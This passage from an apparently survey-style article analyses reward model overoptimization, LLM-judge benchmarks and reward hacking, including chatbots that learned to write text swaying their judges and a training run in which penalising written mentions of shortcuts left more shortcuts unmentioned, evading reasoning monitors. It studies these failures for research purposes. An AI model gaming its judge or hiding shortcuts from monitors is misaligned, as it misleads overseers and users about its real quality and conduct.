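The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which corresponds to n of about 148. Increasing the number of candidates ninefold, from 16 to 148, adds only 0.10 to the gold reward. Increasing it further to 10,000 lowers the gold reward by more than 0.10, although the proxy reward rises by another 1.04. A developer who sees only the proxy column can't tell that the gold reward has fallen.

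At n = 16, the proxy reward already exceeds the gold reward by 0.73, although the answers are still getting better. An inflated score can therefore accompany a real improvement. If a judge's score and people's scores behave in the same way, the gap between them opens with the first step of optimisation, long before people would notice any decline.

Gao and colleagues suggest treating the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as the regressional part of the problem, which comes from noise. They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal Goodhart, which comes from unfamiliar answers. In the example, the regressional part is $0.2d$, and its share of the gap falls from 37% at n = 16 to 22% at n = 10,000 as unfamiliar answers come to matter more.

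### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward reached a higher peak. More training data generally helped too, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on when optimisation stopped helping. The larger chatbot started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The comparison includes only two sizes, both small by current standards.

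Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning didn't help either. Like ending training early, it kept the chatbot closer to its starting point, but the gold reward at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting new labels along the way should help more. If a developer splits the training into $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model and each covering a distance of $d/k$, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a total of

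$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The last term is the gain from the extra rounds. It offsets some of the overoptimization but none of the regressional loss, since $\alpha$ doesn't change. This calculation assumes the coefficients stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. They also didn't expect that their models could manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the formulas may fail for models that can.

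### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization happens even with DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method, they tried seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

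As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With the looser settings, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of a pass through the training data. The smallest model declined soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fit them about as well, so the results don't distinguish between the two.

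Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for answer length, since DPO tends to make models' answers needlessly long. The win rate still rose and then fell, so these methods evidently exaggerate other features too.

Their explanation is that the training data constrain the model too little. Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to a prompt, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons. One annotator preferred A to B, and another preferred B to A. DPO's objective depends only on the probability of A relative to B, measured against the starting model. A chatbot that gives A and B a 50% chance each satisfies this objective perfectly, but so does one that puts almost all its probability on C, which nobody has rated. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible replies, so a great many are unrated, like C. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods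 shifted probability to sequences that were not in the data.

This experiment used GPT-4's win rate as the gold reward, so it can't show what people would have thought of the summaries. It reversed the usual roles on a chatbot benchmark, since people's preferences supplied the training signal and a language model judged the results. The decline was visible because GPT-4 did not share all the errors that the models had learned to exploit.

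### How much can more comparisons help?

Better proxies delay the peak, and the obvious way to get a better proxy is to collect more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the returns diminish very quickly. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the furthest the chatbot may move from its starting point.

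They prove this for a simplified chatbot with a fixed stock of possible answers. The gold rewards of the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt. The starting chatbot chooses among the relevant answers without knowing their rewards. However the developer uses the comparisons, the average gain $\Delta$ satisfies

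$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof sets two separate ceilings. One comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality in information theory limits how much an average can change when a distribution moves by at most $K$. For any positive number $t$, it gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The square root of KL in the earlier formulas comes from this minimum, at least for the early gains.

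The other ceiling comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other relevant answers. Even a developer who knew the exact reward of every compared answer could at most pick the best one, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Substituting roughly $2pM$ for $N$ gives the second half of the bound.

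For example, with $\sigma = 1$ and $p$ = 1%, the data ceiling is 3.90 for 100,000 comparisons and 4.45 for a million, so ten times as much labelling raises it by 14%. Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the bound, so the slow growth is not a product of a loose proof. The procedure compares every pair in a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and then chooses highly ranked ones. They advise letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget leaves gains unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

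The bound describes a plateau, while Gao and colleagues measured a decline, and the proxy explains the difference. Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy in their proof, one that gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Its predictions are right on average, so optimising toward it can't lower the expected gold reward. *Embedded Agency* describes the same remedy when it calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. A real reward model's predictions aren't guaranteed to be right on average for answers unlike those in its training data, so optimising toward them can lower the gold reward.

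To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer and larger models. The gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 that Nvidia had turned into a reward model. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 Arena prompts, each with 600 answers from a small Qwen chatbot, arranged in 300 pairs. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, each proxy chose the best of n answers, with n up to 8,192, and Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

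For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The gain clearly grows far more slowly than the amount of data, but the exact shape is less certain because $\log M$ explained 99.0%. When random errors reversed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ form fit significantly better than every alternative.

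Every prompt contributed exactly 300 comparisons, so increasing $M$ also meant adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The gold rewards were somewhat skewed, whereas the theory assumes a normal distribution, which makes the good fit more impressive. Aouad and colleagues did not involve people or train the chatbot itself, and they leave both for later work.

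### From reward models to benchmark judges

These results become a theory of leaderboard scores if we treat a benchmark's judge as the proxy and Arena voters as the gold model. The gap between the two curves is then the judge gap. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" that is nearly the same quantity but subtracts in the opposite order, so it is negative when a judge overrates an answer.

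A judge is a fixed and imperfect scorer, so a developer who optimises toward it for long enough can raise its score without improving the answers. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the reward from a judge rose during training while a panel of stronger judges scored the answers lower. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learned to include more of what its judge rewarded, meeting 42.5% of such criteria after training compared with 27.6% before, but it became slightly worse at avoiding faults.

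The numbers carry over less well because AlpacaEval's judge is a general-purpose model instructed to compare two answers, not one trained on a known set of votes. There is no $M$ to put into the bound, so a benchmark's makers can't calculate how much optimisation their judge will withstand. Collecting more votes would improve the judge only if someone used them to retrain it or rewrite its instructions. Wang and colleagues describe an AI judge's reward as a compression of "another model's approximation" of human values, including that model's blind spots. Larger proxies allow more optimisation, which suggests that stronger judges would too, but those proxies learned directly from the gold model's labels, and no judge is tied that closely to Arena voters.

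The usual evidence for a judge also comes mostly from answers unlike the ones optimisation selects. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the result of optimisation depends more on the proxy's accuracy among the best answers than on its overall accuracy. AlpacaEval's high correlation with the Arena was measured across finished models of widely varying quality. A developer choosing the best of 10,000 answers is comparing answers almost entirely at the top of the range, where few of those models' answers would be.

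### When the training judge is a relative of the benchmark's judge

The experiments with a gold model use two scorers. A leaderboard often involves three, because developers commonly train against a reward model or judge other than the benchmark's. The benchmark judge's score is then the one to track, and how it changes during training depends on how many errors that judge shares with the training scorer.

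In the worked example, people's score is $d - 0.25d^2$, where the second term comes from errors in the training scorer. If the benchmark's judge shares none of those errors, its score follows the same curve and peaks at $d = 2$, so a developer who stops there loses nothing. If the judge shares all of them, its score never falls. If it shares half, its score is $d - 0.125d^2$, which peaks at $d = 4$. At that point the judge's score is 2 but people's score is back to zero, so a developer who trained until the benchmark stopped improving would have undone the whole improvement.

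Real judges probably fall in between, since Li and colleagues found less preference leakage when the judge was related to the teacher model than when the two were the same model, but still found some. Gao and colleagues cite the similarity between reward models as a reason their setup might not transfer to the real world. A falling benchmark score is therefore a useful warning, but a rising one is weak evidence that people like the answers better, unless the benchmark's judge is known to be unrelated to the training signal.

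Arena votes are not a gold standard either, because voters may choose an answer that only appears to meet their needs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas leave out this additional mismatch.

Finally, a leaderboard doesn't show how hard a developer has optimised. Entries don't include a KL divergence, and the figure would be hard to interpret if they did. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same reward, so two models with the same divergence may have been optimised to different degrees. Selection methods can also differ greatly from each other. Submitting the best of 20 versions of a chatbot involves one choice for the whole benchmark, whereas submitting the best of 16 answers to every AlpacaEval prompt involves 805 choices, each of which can favour an answer the judge overrates.

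## What happens in experiments that use an LLM judge as the training reward?

In 2026 Liu and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, replacing the reward models with language-model judges, and tested some of the resulting chatbots on Arena-Hard. One chatbot with 8 billion parameters scored almost as high on creative writing as o3, one of OpenAI's leading models of 2025, without following the prompts.

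### A gold judge and its imitators

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and these scores served as the gold reward.

Liu and colleagues first trained smaller judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, and trained no chatbot directly against gpt-oss-120b itself. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 examples whose prompts and answers came from the preference data behind Tulu 3. Some learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reason first. The reasoning judges copied the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with a reward of 1 − (error²/81), where the error is the difference between their score and the gold judge's. An error of 3 points gave a reward of 0.89, and an error of 9 points gave 0.

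The small judges then supplied the reward for three chatbots: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. A chatbot wrote eight answers to each prompt, the judge scored them, and training made the better ones more likely. The strength of the push on answer $i$ depended on

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma}$$

where $s_i$ is the answer's score, and $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. If four answers score 8.8 and four score 8.9, $A_i$ is −1 for the first four and +1 for the rest, exactly as if the scores had been 3 and 8. So even when a judge already rates every answer near the maximum, small differences in its scores still steer the training. The scores could differ by tenths of a point because they were averages over the judge's uncertainty. A judge that gave a 60% chance to an 8 and a 40% chance to a 9 produced a score of 8.4.

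Training lasted up to 1,200 steps. During this time, both the small judge and the gold judge scored each chatbot's answers to 1,000 prompts that it had not trained on.

### Judges that score without reasoning

Most of the chatbots trained with judges that gave a score straight away eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their gold scores rose, peaked, and then fell steeply, which is the classic overoptimization curve. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

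A KL penalty didn't prevent it either. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, on the Llama chatbot with the largest judge, and the gold score fell every time. Gao and colleagues had found the same with reward models.

Rubrics looked more promising than the earlier approach. The gold judge wrote grading criteria for each prompt, and a 14-billion-parameter judge used them both in its own training and in training the chatbots. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for the original Qwen3 14B, and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the version trained to imitate the gold judge. The chatbots trained with rubrics still overoptimised.

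### Judges that reason

The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter judges that had learned to reason gave a very different result. The chatbots' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, and did not fall.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Chatbots' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
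| 4B, copied the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, copied the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |
| 4B, learned to reason without copying | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, learned to reason without copying | 86.0 | Fell |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge was a poor predictor of training results. The judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge most, but the chatbots trained with it still overoptimised. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but gold scores rose in training with one and fell with the other. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 ordinary answers from a pool of language models, and by the end of training the chatbots were writing quite different answers.

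Reasoning helped only when the small judge had copied it from the gold judge, and longer reasoning helped more. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring led to worse overoptimization than one that wrote about 200, and one that wrote about 980 gave the best results. The judge's size also mattered, since gold scores still declined with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

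### Beside o3 on Arena-Hard

Rising gold scores did not mean the answers were good. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama chatbot trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The chatbot consistently failed to do what the user had asked, and much of its text was there to influence the judge. The gold judge still gave these answers high scores.

Gao and colleagues' method can't detect this kind of failure because it treats the gold scores as correct by definition. A likely explanation is that a small judge that doesn't reason makes many mistakes that the gold judge doesn't, and a chatbot learns to exploit those first, so the gold score falls. A judge that closely copies the gold judge's reasoning probably makes fewer mistakes of its own, so the chatbot exploits the mistakes both judges share. The gold score then rises while the answers get worse.

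Liu and colleagues next tested the chatbot on the second version of Arena-Hard, which differed from the chatbot's training in three ways. The prompts came from another source, the judge was GPT-4.1 instead of gpt-oss-120b or one of its imitators, and the judge compared each answer with a baseline instead of scoring it alone. The chatbot scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 92.4% for o3.

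They also trained a second Llama chatbot with a judge that compared answers in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers it beat. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long. The "pairwise" chatbot scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard technical prompts.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
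| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single-answer judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The differences between the pairwise chatbot and o3 are within the margin of error. GPT-4.1 also gave the pairwise chatbot far higher win rates than it gave its own answers, so any self-preference did not protect the benchmark. The table has no score for Llama 3.1 8B before training, but that score would probably have been lower than the score of Nemotron, a related model almost nine times its size.

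These scores include Arena-Hard's correction for style. Without it, the pairwise chatbot would have scored 99.2% and 97.2%, well ahead of o3's 89.3% and 80.8%. The correction lowered the pairwise chatbot's scores by 8 to 11 points, but raised both scores of the chatbot trained on single answers by 4 to 5 points.

The transfer to Arena-Hard was limited. The chatbot trained on single answers ranked only 17th of 30 on the hard prompts, and the two Qwen chatbots did not do as well as the Llama one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting models explain the difference, but did not test this.

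### Why an overlap filter could not catch it

An overlap filter looks for benchmark text in the training data, so it would not have detected the chatbot's strategy, which the chatbot learned from the scores its own attempts received. Liu and colleagues don't report searching their 117,000 training prompts for Arena-Hard items, but deleting every match would hardly have changed the result, because the strategy worked on nearly any prompt.

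Testing on fresh prompts would not have exposed the problem either, because $S_J(T)$ and $S_J(D)$ would both have been high and the contamination estimate would have been close to zero. Nearly all the inflation would have been in the judge gap. No human raters scored the Arena-Hard answers, but if they had almost always preferred the baseline's answers, the judge gap on creative writing would have been close to 90 points for the chatbot trained on single answers. The gap is harder to guess for the pairwise chatbot, since its answers did include responses to the prompts.

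### Why a different judge did not catch it

GPT-4.1 evidently shared much of the weakness that the chatbot had learned to exploit in the gold judge. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and Li and colleagues had found that preference leakage can carry over between related models. Liu and colleagues did not try Arena-Hard's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, so their experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot would have done as well with a judge from another company. It might have, since Kuai and colleagues found evidence that models from different companies share mistakes.

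The gold judge's original instructions already required a very low score for any answer written to win a high score. After seeing what the chatbot did, Liu and colleagues changed the wording and structure of the instructions and added rules aimed at that exact behaviour, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

### Choosing answers with a judge

Best-of-n selection optimizes much less strongly against a judge than training does. Choosing the best of 4 answers moves the distribution by a KL divergence of only about 0.64, and the chatbot never learns from the outcome. If only one answer in a million exploits a weakness in the judge, a set of four will rarely include one. The Llama chatbot had written at least 700,000 scored answers before its gold score rose sharply, and training made similar answers more likely after each success.

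The main problem with selection is often that the judge is too imprecise. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 captured only 21% of the possible improvement. It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Results varied widely between judges on a smaller set of 500 prompts, where GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible improvement, Claude Sonnet 4 48%, and Llama 3.3 70B only 19%.

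A weak judge can look much better if the test includes easy choices. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, GPT-5's correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good answers apart. In practice, a judge usually chooses among several similar answers from one model. In a pilot of that kind, with only 24 prompts, the correlation was 0.70, but the judge's choices achieved just 2% of the possible improvement.

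Comparing answers in pairs often gets more information from a judge than scoring them separately. On 3,741 prompts with four answers each, Landesberg found that combining pairwise verdicts captured 51% of the possible improvement, against 21% for separate scores, though few prompts had verdicts for every pair. In a stricter test with a limited budget, pairwise comparison did worse than separate scores. More information doesn't always help in training, because it can include more of the judge's errors. Liu and colleagues' chatbot trained with pairwise comparisons got the highest scores partly by including text aimed at the judge.

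Repeated selection can exploit errors even when no model's weights change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for improving a judge of code quality. The system rewrote the judge's instructions and kept whichever version came closest to the reference ratings. One version replaced the entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, so the software gave everything a default rating of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken instructions.

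The fault was in the software around the judge, and Wahi's evidence is a field report on small test suites, not a controlled experiment. Still, the report shows why more searching won't reliably average out such errors. The search keeps whatever scores best, including versions that score well by mistake.

### Training with a critic

A judge might be harder to exploit if another model pointed out the flaws in each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used competition-style maths problems because a program could check the final answers and show when the judge was wrong. They used these checks to measure progress but not to calculate the reward.

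The model under training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In the ordinary set-up, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether it was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes gave a reward of 0.75.

In the debate set-up, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and wrote a short objection before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so six votes for the solution gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The model was trained on the rewards from both roles.

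Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a judge that approves every solution is right 74% of the time if 74% of the solutions are correct. Its verdicts would contain no information, and they would score no better than chance on correlation.

Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. The model's reward continued to rise while its maths got worse, and it began to add text meant to sway the judge. One kind of added text appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge also checked solutions less thoroughly, as its written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

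With a critic, the judge's reliability held steady for much longer. The model also reached a higher peak accuracy, 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and mostly stayed there. Training directly on the checked answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The stability matters more than the extra 2 points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when to stop training.

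Two other remedies did worse than the ordinary set-up. Asking the model to write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Showing the judge two solutions at once made the model exploit the judge sooner, which is further evidence that pairwise comparison does not prevent exploitation during training.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials with no length limit, its objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, though the objections were then sometimes too short to explain a subtle error. They think that exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training without such limits. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with false objections.

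Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The critic then began inventing mistakes, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again, and accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with one objection. The extra reply had brought no benefit with the ordinary judge.

It is unclear how well debate would work for chatbots. In a maths debate, the critic can point to a wrong step for the judge to check, but a critic of a polite email can only offer another opinion. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on such tasks. They also didn't test their models on a chatbot benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate reduces objective leakage on one.

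### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A related failure affects the monitoring of models rather than chatbot benchmarks. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as satisfying a test without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to this written reasoning.

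By the end of the run, the model used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often. But *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's finding that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, about 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start would have been silent. By the end, there would have been 126 shortcuts, about 46 of them silent, so the number of silent shortcuts would have grown about fourfold. To anyone relying on the written reasoning to monitor the model, the problem would have appeared to be shrinking.

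In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the other run.

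## When is learning what the judge rewards a real improvement?

A developer could object that "objective leakage" is a misleading name for successful training. People like clear, complete answers, and a good judge rewards them. If a chatbot learns from that reward to write such answers, it has become a better chatbot, and its higher score is legitimate.

Objective leakage includes only the part of a gain in the judge's scores that human judgments don't match, so learning what the judge rewards can be partly a real improvement under this definition. The disagreement is about how large the unmatched part usually is.

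### Where the argument breaks

The objection has four steps:

1. The developer wants answers that people prefer.
2. The judge's scores agree well with people's preferences.
3. Training against the judge raises its scores.
4. Therefore, training also produces answers that people prefer.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, because a benchmark's makers measure the agreement in step 2 on existing answers, and training produces new ones.

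*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives conditions under which training on a judge's score does improve the answers. Suppose the score is the answer's true value to people plus an independent error, so that you can't predict from an answer's quality how much the judge overrates it. Suppose also that extreme values of both are very rare, and that nothing limits how good an answer can be. A developer can then raise the true value as far as they like by continuing to loosen the KL penalty.

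Tests on two open reward models suggested that extreme errors are rare. Independence is harder to defend, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that it fails in practice. One reason is that optimisation selects for the judge's errors. Wahi describes an AI agent whose pass rate under its judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system found phrasing that the judge rewarded, while the agent's real precision stayed the same.

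Even when the errors aren't independent, training can help for a while, since the gold reward usually rises before it falls. The objection then also depends on the developer stopping in time. It is most convincing for weak chatbots, which have a lot of obvious room for improvement. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare pairs of answers that it had scored equally. GPT-5 picked the better answer 66.3% of the time when the difference in quality was small and 94.1% of the time when the difference was large. Training with a judge like this could reliably teach a chatbot to answer the question, but the judge would be much less reliable at choosing between two good versions of the same email.

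### What AlpacaFarm found with simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could stand in for people when a developer compares training methods. The study started from a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model, and ran most methods twice. In one run, 13 simulated annotators, built from several OpenAI models and prompts, labelled the training data and scored the finished chatbot. In the other, crowd workers did both.

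The two runs ranked the methods in nearly the same order. The rank correlation was 0.98 over 11 systems, and 0.94 after excluding models the researchers had not trained, such as GPT-4. A developer could therefore use the simulation to choose a method before paying for human labels.

But the correlation is between scores for different chatbots. The crowd workers scored models that had learned from crowd workers, not from the simulation. Dubois and colleagues separately tested models that had learned from the simulation through PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. People compared each chatbot's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

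| Source of the training labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated annotators | 43% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| Crowd workers | 55% |

According to the simulated annotators, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but people saw no improvement. The researchers had deliberately reversed a quarter of the simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency. GPT-4's cleaner labels produced a real gain of 6 points, compared with 11 from human labels. The 11-point gain may be too high, because the workers who scored the chatbot came from the same small group that had labelled its training data.

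With both human labels and noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the final scores, the decline disappeared. Dubois and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's consistency, which makes its preferences easier for a reward model to learn. A developer who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that it was safe to keep optimising, and would have chosen best-of-1,024 selection over PPO, although people preferred PPO.

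### Human votes on a high AlpacaEval score

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives the objection better support. It trained Gemma-2-9B, a small Google chatbot, with a variant of DPO that scores an answer by the average log probability of its tokens and needs no frozen copy of the starting model. The chatbot wrote up to five answers to each training prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM ranked them.

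The chatbot's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 40.8% to 59.1%. Meng and colleagues used only automated scores during development, then submitted their best model to the Arena. It ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Arena votes weren't used to choose which version to submit, so the voters' preference is good evidence of a real improvement.

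The size of the improvement is less certain. The chatbot scored 17 points above a version of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, but 24 models ranked above it in the Arena. Meng and colleagues report Arena ranks but not vote shares, so nobody can calculate how much of the 21-point AlpacaEval gain Arena voters would have confirmed.

The same method had a worse side effect on Llama-3-8B. After users complained that the released model had become worse at other tasks, Meng and colleagues retrained it with different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model.

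| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | School maths (GSM) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Lowest learning rate | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Middle learning rate | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Highest learning rate (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The model gained its first 18.6 points on AlpacaEval with almost no loss elsewhere. The next 9.1 points came with a drop of nearly 20 points in maths. People might still have preferred the released model's emails, so the drop doesn't prove that the last 9 points were leakage. But a developer choosing a version by AlpacaEval score would have picked the one that was much worse at maths.

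In a larger experiment that also used human votes, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one chatbot against several reward models and entered the resulting chatbots in the Arena. They report the results in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models agree with a fixed set of labels, tended to produce chatbots that voters liked less. Agreement with those labels was therefore a poor guide to which reward model would improve a chatbot most.

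### Is a judge right to prefer its own answers?

A student model that imitates its judge will score well with that judge. The gain is more likely to be real if the judge's own answers are better than the ones it rejects. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges prefer their own answers because they are better, using maths, general knowledge and programming tasks where they could check which answer was correct.

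Eleven open-weight models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Every judge saw each pair twice, in both orders. Chen and colleagues then looked at the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct and calculated two figures:

- The legitimate share is the proportion of a judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the correct one. For the two strongest judges, Qwen 2.5 72B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it was 95% to 97% in maths and 81% to 89% in the other subjects.
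- The harmful rate is how often a judge votes for itself when its own answer is wrong and the other is right. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it was 86% in maths and 73% in general knowledge.

Both figures can be high because a strong model is seldom the one with the wrong answer. Suppose a judge's own answer is right on 96 of 100 such questions, and it always votes for itself on those. If it also votes for itself on 86% of the other 4, about 96.5% of its votes for itself are correct. A judge that always voted for itself, without reading the answers, would reach 96%. The legitimate share therefore mostly measures how well the model does the task, not how well it judges.

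Chen and colleagues found that letting the judge reason at length before its verdict lowered the harmful rate. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments with their control for poor judging and found that reasoning helped less consistently. By their measure, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong maths answers a 54.1% chance of being better, but subtracting its support for other models' wrong answers left only 20 percentage points.

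A judge that can't solve a problem gives a developer a poor training signal for it, whether the judge favours its own answers or simply makes mistakes. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 questions and grade chatbots' answers to them. The researchers also collected grades for answers to 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after finding faults in 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written.

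Without an expert's reference answer, judges agreed closely with experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly. When GPT-4o had only its own answer as a reference, its agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving judges the experts' answers restored much of the agreement. A chatbot that learns from a judge without expert answers may therefore improve on subjects the judge knows and learn the judge's mistakes on the rest.

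The judging instructions also affect a judge's accuracy. Frick and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. Claude 3.5 picked the correct one 68% of the time with Arena-Hard's instructions and 59% with AlpacaEval's.

### People reward format too

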